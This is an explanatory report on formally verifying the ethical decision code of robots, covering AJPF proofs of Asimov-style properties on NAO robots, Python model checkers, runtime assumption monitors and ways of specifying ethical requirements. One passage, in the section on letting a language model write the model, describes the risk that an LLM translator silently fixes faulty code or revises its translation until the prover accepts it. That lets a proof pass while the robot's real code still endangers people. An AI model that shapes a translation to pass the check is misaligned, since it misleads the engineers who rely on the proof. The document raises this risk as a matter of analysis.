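The programmer decides whether a fact such as "the human is close to danger" is a belief or a calculation. Bremner and colleagues recommend storing sensor input as beliefs, but say the choice makes little difference to the verification.

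This translation is a clear improvement on the hand-written Java engine. When a programmer swaps two lines in the comparison function, the next translation includes the change. Previously, somebody had to notice the change and update the Java program.

However, the translator can't ensure that the ethics are in the translated part. A programmer could write a comparison function with a single test, `score(x) > score(y)`, and put the old weighted sum inside `score`. The translator would accept it, and AJPF could prove that the robot always picks the task with the higher score, but that proof would include nothing about humans. The library encourages a clean separation, but someone still has to check that the programmer made one.

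### What stays outside the model

The proofs still hold if there is a mistake in the simulator, the planner or a threshold. For example, if the planner fails to propose the only place where the robot could stop the human, the decision module correctly chooses the best of the remaining tasks, but the human may still reach the danger.

The paper accidentally includes an example of a mistake that AJPF would not detect. Its formal definition of "better" reverses the inequality for distance from danger, so read literally, it ranks the task that leaves the human closer to danger as better. This is presumably a misprint, since the explanation in words and the experiments show the intended meaning. But if the Python code had contained the same reversal, the results from AJPF would have been identical, because AJPF receives "x is better for the human" as an input and never compares the distances itself.

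The translated rules may also behave differently from the running program. The team wrote a Java version of BDIPython's reasoning cycle and did not prove that it behaves like the Python one. The translator does not analyse the functions that a rule body calls, so if such a function changed the belief dictionary directly, the model would treat the call as an external action and leave the beliefs unchanged.

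Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that using AJPF was a compromise. It limited the size of the search, and although it can usually prove properties of the code that will run, it could not do so here because the robot runs Python. For full assurance, they recommended a model checker that works directly on Python, or a version of AJPF for Jython, which runs Python programs on Java.

### Verifying Python directly

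Tools for checking Python already existed then. Gupta and colleagues mention Nagini, which proves properties of Python programs with declared data types, and CrossHair, which searches for inputs that break a stated requirement. *ESBMC-Python* (Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a model checker for Python by connecting the language to ESBMC, an established checker for C programs.

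ESBMC-Python is a bounded model checker, so it follows loops and repeated calls only up to a set limit. It translates the program into a logical formula, adds the negation of the requirement and uses a solver to look for values that satisfy both. Any such values are a counterexample. Farias and colleagues tested it on 85 small programs, and it gave the right answer for all of them, taking about 30 milliseconds each. It also found a real error in the official Python specification of the Ethereum blockchain, where a number could overflow to zero and then be used as a divisor.

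The tool can check a single function for all possible inputs, which would suit the part of the ethical module that AJPF leaves out. The test for the human's danger might look like this, with x and y as the human's distances from danger under two tasks:

```
def better_for_human(x: float, y: float) -> bool:
    return (x >= 1.0 and y < 1.0) or (y < x and x < 1.0)
```

An engineer could require that the function never ranks the smaller distance above the larger one. If someone had reversed the inequalities, the solver would quickly find a counterexample such as x = 0.5 and y = 1.6.

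A second requirement could be that two tasks tie only if both distances are at least 1 m or the distances are equal. The function above violates this when the simulator fails and returns "not a number", a special value that Python uses for undefined results. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false, so the task whose simulation failed ties with all the others. The robot might then choose that task because it is closest to the objective, even though the simulator has not predicted what would happen to the human.

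The rest of the decision module would be harder to check this way. BDIPython stores its beliefs in dictionaries, which are not among the supported features that Farias and colleagues list in 2024. Python also lets a variable hold a number and later hold text. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development, explains that the checker works out types in advance and rejects or approximates the parts of a program where they remain ambiguous.

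PastaLean instead translates Python into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Its translator follows fixed rules and produces two versions of each program. The version for running uses the same approximate decimal numbers as Python, and the version for proving uses exact real numbers. The real numbers don't include the value "not a number", so a proof about the second version could miss the error in the example. Gupta and colleagues report that the tool handles at least 92% of the programs in three collections of programming exercises. By default, it treats shared data as if each part of the program had its own copy, and a programmer has to switch on a more complex translation for code where this matters.

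*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) describes a check that the e-puck project lacked. VeriPy can prove that two versions of a Python function give the same result for every input that the old version accepts. For example, it proved this for two algorithms from the web framework Django that convert numbers to text. Such a proof would let an engineer rewrite an ethical comparison and be sure that the robot's choices stay the same. VeriPy compares only Python code, so it could not have compared the e-puck's code with its Java replacement.

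Proving the properties of a 37-line function that reads times of day took 976 lines of supporting Lean code, although a second proof tool, Dafny, needed none. Lwin states that the proofs apply to a translated model, and that nobody has proved the whole translation correct. Verifying Python directly therefore still involves a model, but the engineer no longer writes it by hand.

None of the published tests of these tools involves a robot's ethical code. Most use programming exercises, blockchain software or general-purpose libraries. The *ESBMC* survey mentions robots only as a use for its C and C++ checker. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (2024) describes an algorithm that automatically builds models from the source code of robot programs, but these models cover how the programs exchange messages.

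Most work on machine ethics has started from a model rather than from a robot's existing code. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), for example, represents ethical decisions as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. BDIPython still seems to be the closest anyone has come to verifying a working robot's ethical code from its Python source.

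### Letting a language model write the model

A language model can translate Python that a fixed translator does not support. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to turn 400 short Python programs into TLA+, a language for model checking. With up to three attempts, the best language model produced a working TLA+ model for 66% of the programs. On average, its working models reproduced about half of the states in reference models that people had corrected. The newest language model tested dates from May 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what language models can do at the end of 2026.

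Chen and colleagues found that nested loops and complicated data structures caused the most trouble. BDIPython's translatable rules contain neither, so they should be among the easier programs to convert, but a reliable translator already exists for them.

A more lasting problem is that a language model may correct a program while translating it, turning incorrect Python into correct Lean. Gupta and colleagues give this as their reason for using fixed rules instead. If a language model translated the ethical module, it would probably write the reversed inequality the right way round. The proof would then succeed, even though the robot's own code would still prefer the task that endangers the human.

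The risk grows if the system keeps revising its translation until the proof tool accepts it. *TrustedCode* (2026) describes such a loop, where a language model translates Python for the proof tool Why3 and uses the error messages in its next attempt. Fixing a syntax error this way is harmless, but the loop could also change what the translated program does.

Translation between ordinary programming languages gives some idea of how often translating a program changes its meaning. *IRONPROOF* (2026) reports a test from April 2026 in which a language model translated business programs from COBOL into Python. In one group of 94 programs, a solver found that 30 of the translations (32%) behaved differently from the originals. In August, the solver also refuted six translations made by the project's own rule-based translator. In both cases the solver could find the errors because it had a formal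 version of the original program to compare with, and Python programs usually don't have one.

Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a language model formalises a Python program and Dafny checks the result. When the check finds an input that breaks the requirement, anyone can run the original program on that input to see whether it fails. No single run can confirm a proof. A language model could therefore already help find errors in a robot's ethical code, even if nobody relied on its translation for a guarantee.

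### Robots steered by language models

If a language model chooses a robot's actions, there may be no ethical code to separate. The robot's choice to step in front of a person instead of continuing its errand depends on billions of weights that also determine the model's grammar and its knowledge of kitchens. The difficulties with the e-puck's four weights therefore arise on a much larger scale, and, unlike the e-puck's program, the model can't be rewritten as a few rules.

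An engineer can still check the outputs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking to the text that a language model generates. This is possible in principle because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, much as a Markov chain assigns a probability to each possible next state. But with 50,000 options at each step, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten steps, so any practical check has to leave out most of them. The check also covers only the response to one prompt, whereas a robot's situation changes every second.

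Another approach is to keep the ethical layer and replace the controller that proposes tasks with the language model. The decision module doesn't depend on where the tasks come from, so its proofs would still hold. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes something similar for agents that learn by trial and error. A separate ethics module works out the agent's obligations, and other components make the agent comply. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report to which Dennis and Fisher contributed, notes that systems with explicit rules are often easier to understand and verify, while learned systems usually cope better with large and complex problems.

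The approach works as long as the layer can measure what matters. Distance from a dangerous object is easy to compute, but a household robot might have to judge whether a remark would humiliate someone, or whether a person who refuses medicine understands the consequences. If engineers let a language model make that judgement and pass its answer to the decision module as a belief, AJPF can still prove that the module uses the answer correctly. The proof would not cover the ethical judgement itself, which is also outside the proof in the robot-arm governor by Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut.

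## What was proved about the separated module, and at what cost

AJPF could now check an automatic translation of the decision module's rules, but it still needed a verification environment to supply the module's inputs. For this, Bremner and colleagues used the method from *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2014). In this method, an engineer lists every piece of information the agent receives from outside, and the model checker tries every combination.

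### Supplying every combination

The team checked the version of the module that applies when a human has given the robot a command. The environment always reports the same two or three tasks as available and picks everything else at random. For two tasks, x and y, the inputs are:

| Input | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Human already close to danger | yes, no |
| Better for the human | x, y, tie |
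| Better for the commanded objective | x, y, tie |
| Better for the robot's own safety | x, y, tie |
| Shorter walk | x, y |
| Longer wait | x, y |

This gives 2 × 3³ × 2² = 216 combinations. The "unconstrained" environment does make one small assumption, because it leaves out ties for walks and waits, which the team assumed never occur.

Three tasks form three pairs, and the environment picks the results for each pair separately, so the number of combinations rises to 2 × 108³, or about 2.5 million.

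### One property for each law

The three properties correspond to Asimov's three laws. Let x be the task that the module has chosen and y any other available task.

- Human safety: y is not better than x for the human.
- Obedience: if y is better for the commanded objective, then x is better for the human.
- Self-protection: if y is better for the robot's own safety, then x is better for the human or for the objective.

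The operator P, for facts that are perceptible in the agent's environment, here covers the results of the Python comparisons. In AJPF's notation the properties are:

```
Human safety:
  □( B(current_task(x)) → ¬P(better_for_human(y, x)) )

Obedience:
  □( B(current_task(x)) ∧ P(better_for_objective(y, x))
       → P(better_for_human(x, y)) )

Self-protection:
  □( B(current_task(x)) ∧ P(better_for_robot(y, x))
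       → P(better_for_human(x, y)) ∨ P(better_for_objective(x, y)) )
```

All three properties are relative to the other tasks the robot could have chosen. A robot that lets a person walk into danger still satisfies the human safety property if none of those tasks would have been better for that person.

### Mistakes in the printed properties

The formulas above follow Bremner and colleagues' verbal explanations, but the accepted manuscript of their article prints two of the three differently. In both the manuscript and the team's supplementary material, the symbol ≺ means "is preferable to". With that meaning, the printed human safety property forbids the robot to choose a task that is better for the human than the alternative, which is the opposite of Asimov's first law.

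The self-protection property as printed swaps the human's danger with the robot's. Its condition is that task y is better for the human than the chosen task x. A correct module never chooses x in that case, so the condition is never true. The property therefore holds trivially and doesn't test self-protection.

The manuscript reverses the definition of "better", so ≺ means "is worse than". This reading corrects the human safety property but makes the previously correct obedience property wrong. No single reading of ≺ makes all three formulas match their explanations.

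The names don't match either, because the module records its choice as a belief called "current_task" and the three printed properties refer to "current_plan". The module never holds a belief about a current plan, so if AJPF had checked the properties under that name, it would have accepted all three whatever the rules were.

These are probably slips in writing up the work, since the explanations and the robot's behaviour are consistent with each other. The successful runs alone cannot confirm this, because AJPF would have rejected the printed human safety property under the right name and accepted it under the wrong one. The files in the team's archive at the University of Liverpool should show which formulas AJPF checked. An easy precaution in any such project is to reverse one of the module's rules and make sure that the model checker reports a counterexample.

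### Seconds for two tasks, days for three

Bremner and colleagues ran the checks on a four-core iMac with 8 GB of memory.

| | Two tasks | Three tasks, with added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Human safety | 43 s | 64 h 10 min |
| Obedience | 48 s | 72 h 33 min |
| Self-protection | 52 s | 76 h 19 min |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

Adding a third task multiplied the number of states by about 1,400 and the time by more than 5,000. The figures for three tasks come from a run in which added assumptions constrained the environment. The team had first tried a run without those assumptions and stopped it after a week.

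Three days is a long time to verify a module with two rules, but the computer does the work unattended. To verify another module written in BDIPython, a programmer only has to list its sensor inputs and Python calculations, and does not have to write a model by hand.

### When no task is best

A module that never chose a task would satisfy all three properties, because each of them says something only about a chosen task. The team therefore tried to prove that the module eventually chooses one:

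```
◇( B(current_task(task1)) ∨ B(current_task(task2)) ∨ B(current_task(task3)) )
```

AJPF quickly found a counterexample. The module chooses nothing if the comparisons form a cycle, and the unconstrained environment can produce one because it sets the result for each pair separately. Each of the three pairs can go either way, which gives eight equally frequent outcomes, two of which are cycles.

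Real distances cannot produce such a cycle. If task 1 leaves the human further from danger than task 2 does, and task 2 further than task 3, then task 1 also leaves the human further from danger than task 3. The counterexample arose because the model of the environment allowed an impossible combination of distances, so it is not evidence about the robot.

The team therefore built a constrained environment with two assumptions. The first is that each comparison, such as "better for the human", is transitive, so if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. The second is that the overall comparison is transitive and antisymmetric, so two different tasks cannot each be better than the other.

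The second assumption is necessary because ties can create a cycle even when every individual comparison is transitive. Suppose x is better than z for the human, y ties with both, and the order for the objective is z, y, x from best to worst. Then x beats z because it is better for the human, but z beats y and y beats x because the objective decides ties.

The module's thresholds rule this out. If y ties with both x and z, all three must leave the human far enough from danger, and then x and z tie as well. The supplementary material gives an informal proof that goes through the cases one at a time. There is also a shorter argument. With a threshold of 1 m, comparing two distances from danger gives the same result as comparing

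min(distance, 1 m)

and preferring the larger value, because any distance beyond 1 m then counts as exactly 1 m. The other thresholds work in a similar way. Each task therefore amounts to a short list of numbers, and the module compares two lists as a dictionary compares two words, by the first place where they differ. Dictionary order has no cycles.

Two lists could still be identical. The informal proof assumes that no two tasks ever share a distance or a time, and Bremner and colleagues leave removing this assumption to future work. If the two best tasks tied on everything, neither would beat the other, and the robot would choose nothing. A failed simulation could have the same effect. If the simulator returned "not a number" for y's distance from danger, y could tie with every other task for the human, and the cycle in the example would become possible.

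The two assumptions leave roughly 460,000 of the 2.5 million combinations. Searching only these, AJPF proved in about three days that the module always chooses a task. It also proved the three Asimov properties. If the time is proportional to the number of combinations, the abandoned run would have taken about 15 to 18 days, provided the computer had enough memory. The assumptions therefore saved time on the Asimov properties, but they were necessary for proving that the module always chooses a task, which is false without them.

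### Five trials with NAO robots

The team also tested the complete robot, with one NAO robot running the ethical layer and another as the proxy human. The 3 by 2.5 m arena contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe object, B. The first four trials used the new decision module to repeat experiments by Vanderelst and Winfield, and the fifth added the rules about waiting and walking.

| Trial | Proxy human | Robot's goal | Tasks compared | What the robot did |
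|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, its own goal | 2 | Walked to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | A, by command | 2 | Walked to A |
| Rescue | Walked towards A | B, its own goal | 5 | Intercepted the human, then walked to B |
| Rescue despite a command | Walked towards A | A, by command | 5 | Intercepted the human, then walked to A |
| Rescue with the waiting rule | Walked towards A | B, its own goal | 5 | Intercepted the human closer to A, then walked to B |

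The first two trials differed only in who set the goal, and the robot's behaviour changed as Asimov's second law requires. The robot avoided the dangerous object when it had no command, but walked up to the object when given one.

Bremner and colleagues present one trial for each set-up and describe it as representative of several. They do not report how many trials they ran or whether any failed. Their five successes in five presented trials therefore do not establish a success rate, and cannot be compared with the 33 e-puck runs, in which Winfield's team counted the failures. Presenting single trials does let the team go through the robot's logs and show which comparison led to each choice.

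In the first rescue, the robot predicted the walking times inaccurately and intercepted the proxy human from the side, but it succeeded because it kept replanning. AJPF's proofs would have held even if the proxy human had reached A.

The interception was better in the trial with the waiting rule. The robot was now standing on the proxy human's path when the two met, and the team credits the extra waiting time together with frequent replanning. But the team had also lowered the danger threshold from 1.5 m to 1 m to fit the rules into its small arena. In the earlier rescue, both acceptable interception points were within 1.5 m of the dangerous object, so the robot picked the one less dangerous for itself. Both points counted as safe for the robot only under the lower threshold, and without that change the waiting rule would not have affected its choice.

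The team reports proofs for a version of the module that includes both a command and the rules about waiting and walking. None of the five trials used exactly that version. The trials with commands had those rules switched off, and the trial with the rules had no command. This hardly matters for the rescue despite a command, because the three Asimov properties do not concern waiting or walking. In the trials without a command, the module skips the comparison of objectives, and the team reports no separate proof for that case.

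### Three tasks in the proof, five in the arena

The largest proof covers three tasks, but the robot compared five in all three rescue trials. The controller proposed two, and the planner adds three more whenever all of the controller's proposals would leave the human too close to danger. Bremner and colleagues consider a proof for three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but the module has to find the best of all five.

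Perhaps the team reasoned that the controller's tasks no longer matter at that point, since both have already been judged unsafe for the human. They usually don't, but an interception can also be unsafe. In the first rescue trial, one of the three interception points also left the proxy human too close to danger. If all three had done so, the module would have had to choose the least bad of five unsatisfactory tasks, and it could have chosen one of the controller's.

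For the three Asimov properties, it matters little that only two tasks were checked, because each property concerns one pair of tasks at a time. The module chooses x only if x beats every other task in a direct comparison. If x beats y, then y is not better for the human, and y can be better for the objective only if x is better for the human. The check of two tasks therefore covers every pair in a larger set, whether or not the comparison is transitive.

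We need transitivity to show that the module chooses a task at all. If we start with any of the five tasks and keep moving to one that beats the current task, we can never return to an earlier task, because the comparison is transitive and antisymmetric. We must therefore stop after at most four moves, at a task that nothing beats. If there are no ties, that task beats all the others and the module chooses it.

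These two arguments close the gap only for the rules as the team wrote them down, not for the program that carries them out. BDIPython finds the best task by going through the agent's beliefs twice, and a programming mistake in that search might appear only when there is a fourth or fifth task. Checking five tasks with AJPF is unrealistic, because they form ten pairs and about 4 × 10²⁰ combinations. AJPF would also check the Java counterpart of BDIPython, which might not contain the mistake. An engineer could get better evidence in an afternoon by giving the Python function a few million random lists of five tasks and checking each answer against a comparison of all the pairs.

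There are other reasons to keep the number of tasks small. The team wanted the robot to respond quickly, and Vanderelst and Winfield cite research in which the best model of human reasoning had people weighing at most two or three strategies at once. A robot limited to three tasks would also match the one in the proof.

### Warning when an assumption fails

Arithmetic justifies the assumption that distances are transitive, but Bremner and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the correctness of assumptions about people or machinery. They refer to a method for checking such assumptions while the robot is operating. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues introduced it in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018), using a car's cruise control as an example.

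The engineer writes the assumptions once, as a pattern that describes which sequences of events can occur. An event is a new belief, the removal of a belief or an action by the agent. Before deployment, software uses the pattern to generate an environment for AJPF that produces only the permitted events. During operation, a monitor checks the actual events against the same pattern and raises an error at the first one it doesn't permit. A change to the pattern therefore applies to both the environment and the monitor.

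The cruise control program has four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. The original program did not let the driver accelerate in unsafe conditions. The team removed this restriction because many people think a car should not override its driver. They then wanted to prove that the car always eventually either believes that it is safe or brakes.

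This is false in the unconstrained environment, because the driver might keep accelerating when it is unsafe. It is true if we assume that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. After completing the proof, the team ran the program in a motorway simulator, where accelerating in unsafe conditions could crash the car. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. A longer paper by the team, *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), describes the car as being in an "unverified state" from then on.

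Because a warning alone doesn't prevent a crash, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the system could then hand control to a human or to a simpler failsafe program. If the warning comes during testing, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the verification. The team also cautions that a broken assumption isn't necessarily dangerous, since a driver who presses both pedals at once may do no harm. Their monitor cannot distinguish harmless violations from serious ones.

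In a later version, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, let engineers write assumptions in something close to English. They measured the effect on two programs:

| Program | Without assumptions | With assumptions | Monitor's average time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s | 0.5 ms |
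| Simulated Mars rover | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s | 0.68 ms |

One of the cruise control assumptions is that the driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit. This is odd, because the program is meant to accelerate to the limit by itself. In ordinary use, the monitor would presumably report a violation the first time the program did this. AJPF cannot detect such a mistake, because it explores only what the assumptions allow.

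The rover example shows that a warning can come late. The monitor checked the assumption that a command to open the rover's mast always succeeds, and the team made the mast fail on purpose. The monitor raised the error only when the rover began its next action, turning its wheels, because until then the belief that the mast was open could still have arrived.

The monitor can also be wrong. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) warn that programs usually receive their inputs through a software library, which may change the format. They therefore added a second verification step before deployment to ensure that every alarm corresponds to a real violation. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), by another team, tested monitoring on a simulated service robot and could ensure the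 robot's safety in more situations than its design assumptions had covered.

Bremner and colleagues do not report using a monitor on the NAO robot. A monitor that checked for cycles among the comparisons would be easy to build and fast enough for a robot that decides once a second. It would catch a failed simulation that left the robot without a best task, but it would miss inaccurate predictions, because comparisons of wrong distances are still transitive.

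The more important assumptions are in the robot's simulator, outside the proof. The simulator assumes that people walk in straight lines and stop near the robot, and a monitor could check both assumptions against the tracking camera data. It might detect that a person has left a straight line early enough for the robot to change its plan. But it would not detect a failure to stop until the person was already walking past the robot towards the danger.

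## Stating the ethical requirement that the code is checked against

A model checker can check only requirements that someone has written as formulas. For the NAO robot, Bremner and colleagues took their three formulas from Asimov's laws, which are already ranked. Designers of a real care robot or aircraft have no such ranking, and people disagree about the right answer to many ethical dilemmas. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) reviewed their own proofs and found two kinds of property that they could state despite these problems.

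One kind of property concerns the reasoning mechanism. It states that the system always selects the least unethical option according to an ethical theory or ranking that the designers chose. The Asimov properties and those of the e-puck's precedence filter are of this kind. The other kind concerns named scenarios. It states that the system does what people agreed in advance it should do in a particular situation.

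### A fire at night

A system can have the mechanism property and still fail in an obvious scenario. Dennis and Fisher discovered this with a smart home that controlled the lights and could tell people to evacuate. It reasoned with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad consequences. In their version, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

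1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The values of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The programmers gave people's safety a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. They also wrote down some common-sense causes. People can see if it is daytime or the lights are on, and they leave the house if there is an evacuation attempt and they can see. If there is a fire at night, the house has four options:

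| Option | Result | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in danger | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | People can see but stay | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation | People cannot see, so they stay | 0 |
| Do both | People leave safely | 9 |

Only the last option has a positive total, but it breaks condition 4. The program counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, nobody would have got out, so "lights on", which has a value of −1 because it uses a little electricity, is a bad means to a good end. The house therefore has no permissible option and leaves people in the fire.

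Dennis and Fisher wanted the house to always evacuate people in a fire, whether by day or by night. That scenario property is false, even though the house could be proved to apply double effect correctly.

Some researchers argue that such proofs are unnecessary if the people affected have approved the rules. Dennis and Fisher reject this argument because each line of the model in the example looks reasonable, and many people would have approved it without noticing the problem, which the programmers themselves had missed.

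They then could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. "Lights on" would then have a value of 0 and "electricity used" −1. People escape because of the light, not the electricity use, so condition 4 would no longer forbid the evacuation. This would also solve a second problem in the simplified model they print, where "lights on" is an intended consequence and its negative value breaks condition 2. Someone would still have to list people's safety as an intended consequence to satisfy condition 3.

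The solution seems right for electricity, but it could also permit serious harm. A programmer could model pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley by giving "body stops trolley" a value of 0 and making the person's death a further consequence. The act would then not violate condition 4, even though the doctrine is largely meant to forbid such acts. The verdict depends on how the programmer divides up events, which is hard to judge when approving a list of rules.

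### Ranking violations in the air

ETHAN, a language for BDI agents, uses a ranking instead of theories of this kind. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built it in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* for unmanned aircraft that may face situations where every option breaks a rule. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that programmers have already checked against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the current plan isn't working, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical principles it might violate.

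The ranking of the principles depends on the phase of flight. In one scenario, where the brakes fail while the aircraft is lining up for take-off, damage to the aircraft itself has rank 1 (least serious), a collision with airport hardware rank 2, a collision with a person rank 3 and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 4.

| Route | Possible violations | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself, collision with runway lights | 1, 2 |
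| Turn right | Damage to itself, collision with a staff member | 1, 3 |
| Straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares the most serious violations first, so it turns left. If two plans tie, it compares the next most serious. In a low-fuel scenario, the agent chooses to land on an empty road (violating principles of ranks 4 and 2) rather than in a field with power lines (ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1) or a field with people (ranks 5 and 2).

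The ranking ignores how likely a violation is and how bad it would be. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person therefore counts for more than the near-certain loss of the aircraft. This makes the agent's choices easy to predict and verify, but few pilots would reason this way.

For the proof, Dennis and colleagues used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any time. The rules require a right turn, which fails. The planner then offers a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. AJPF explored every order in which these plans could succeed or fail, and proved four properties of this form:

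□( B(agent, its plan violates φ) → every untried plan violates φ or another principle on a list of those at least as serious )

Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. Together, the four properties show that the agent breaks a principle only if every other untried plan breaks one at least as serious.

The four properties do not quite show that the agent picks the most ethical plan. Suppose the left turn has failed. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft. The emergency landing carries the same risk, and it also risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks a rule about low flying. An agent that chose the landing would violate two more principles than necessary and still satisfy all four properties, because the most serious violation is the same in both plans. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of the same form can establish that the agent always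 chooses the most ethical plan.

A misprint in the paper shows why scenario properties are also useful. The program listing for the brake failure reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damage to the aircraft itself and 1 to a collision with a manned aircraft. With those numbers and the published definition, the program would have driven straight at the manned aircraft. A mechanism property that referred to the stored ranking would still have held, because the program would have chosen the least unethical route by that ranking. In the paper's account, the agent turned left, so the listing is presumably wrong. A scenario property for the brake failure would catch such a reversal, as would properties like the four above, where the order is written out separately.

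*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) states that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs", so this proof, like the earlier ones, does not cover mistakes in what the agent is told. Dennis and Fisher also describe a scenario from this work in which an aircraft has to make an emergency landing. They checked every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available.

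### Rules that contradict each other

Care robots need rules from nurses, lawyers and patients, most of whom don't write logic. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a process for turning such people's concerns into checkable rules. The participants start with a broad principle, such as respect for autonomy, and look for something the robot can detect that could represent it, such as whether the person agrees to a call for help. They then write rules in a restricted form of English. Two of the rules for a home-care robot amount to this:

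- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Both rules are reasonable, but model checking showed that the robot cannot always obey both. If a person falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot has to call by the third minute but must not call before the fourth. With the times in the rules, this conflict arises whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the refusal. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute so that it always ends before the deadline. But the robot might still wait for most of a minute during a fire. An explicit exception for fires seems better, although model checking cannot determine which solution to prefer.

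A second tool checks the whole set of rules against a list of harms and useful tasks, which the people involved have to write first. It looks for harms that the rules fail to prevent and tasks that they make impossible.

Even the word "unless" needs a precise meaning. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise. Under one rule, the robot shows a resting patient the next exercise after a minute, unless the patient has done too few repetitions (encourage them), unless the robot has already encouraged them (ask what they want), unless the exercises have caused a physical problem (suspend the session and alert a nurse). In the paper's general explanation, the last "unless" whose condition is true takes priority, so a physical problem always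 stops the session. According to the discussion of this rule, however, the robot checks for physical problems only after encouraging the patient. On that reading, a patient who is in pain but has finished every repetition would get another exercise. The team thinks that severe problems belong in the robot's ordinary program, outside the ethical rules. Anyone verifying the rule would first have to choose between the two readings.

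### What recent methods check

Other recent work uses the words "verification" and "ethical" for quite different checks.

| Work | What the researchers checked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and Smith | Whether an aircraft can reach certain states after they removed forbidden moves | Six queries on models with 3 to 40 obstacles |
| *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* | Structural errors in the rules and agreement with an expert's model | 12 rules and two reference cases, one of which failed |
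| Zhong and colleagues | Quality of rules and code from a language model | Similarity score of 0.82 and code generation success of 82.2% |

*Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to label an aircraft's actions on the ground as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, turning right into an obstacle is forbidden. An algorithm deletes the forbidden moves from the model, and a model checker then evaluates queries about what remains. Each query took about 40 to 116 milliseconds, and the times grew slowly with the number of obstacles.

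Five of the six questions are about whether *some* path has a given feature, such as the aircraft eventually taking off. This is useful for finding a plan, but it doesn't show that the aircraft behaves well on every path. Checking for forbidden moves would be pointless, because the algorithm has already deleted them. None of the six questions tests the labels, which contain all the ethics.

*A Fuzzy Approach* tests its ethical content more directly. A care robot has to decide what to do when a competent adult refuses medicine. It uses rules written in fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. The robot estimates the risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental state, then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again immediately. The structural check found no missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules.

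A comparison with an expert's model then showed that the robot's rules ignored the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. Like the smart home's rules, they were structurally sound but lacked an important ethical consideration. After adding this factor, the researchers tested two cases for which the expert had specified results. In one, "the risk is high" had to be true to a degree above 0.70, and the rules gave 0.72. In the other, "try again later" had to exceed the same threshold, and the paper reports 0.64. The paper's formula gives about 0.51 instead, but both figures are below the threshold.

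*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to draft ethical rules. The user enters a planning problem and broad principles such as privacy, then corrects the drafts and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The language model turns the rules into code for a planner, which the user also reviews. Finally, the system shows the resulting plan next to one made without ethical rules.

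This reduces the work of writing rules, but the result is not formally verified. The similarity score measures how close sentences are in meaning, which is weak evidence for ethical rules, since "tell the family" and "do not tell the family" can score as very similar. The planner also uses costs, which raise the same problem as the weights in the e-puck's score. The figures come from a language model released in early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. A greater obstacle is that users have to review planning code, and Zhong and colleagues admit that most of the intended users could not do this. A model checker could help by testing the drafted rules on scenarios the user describes in ordinary language.

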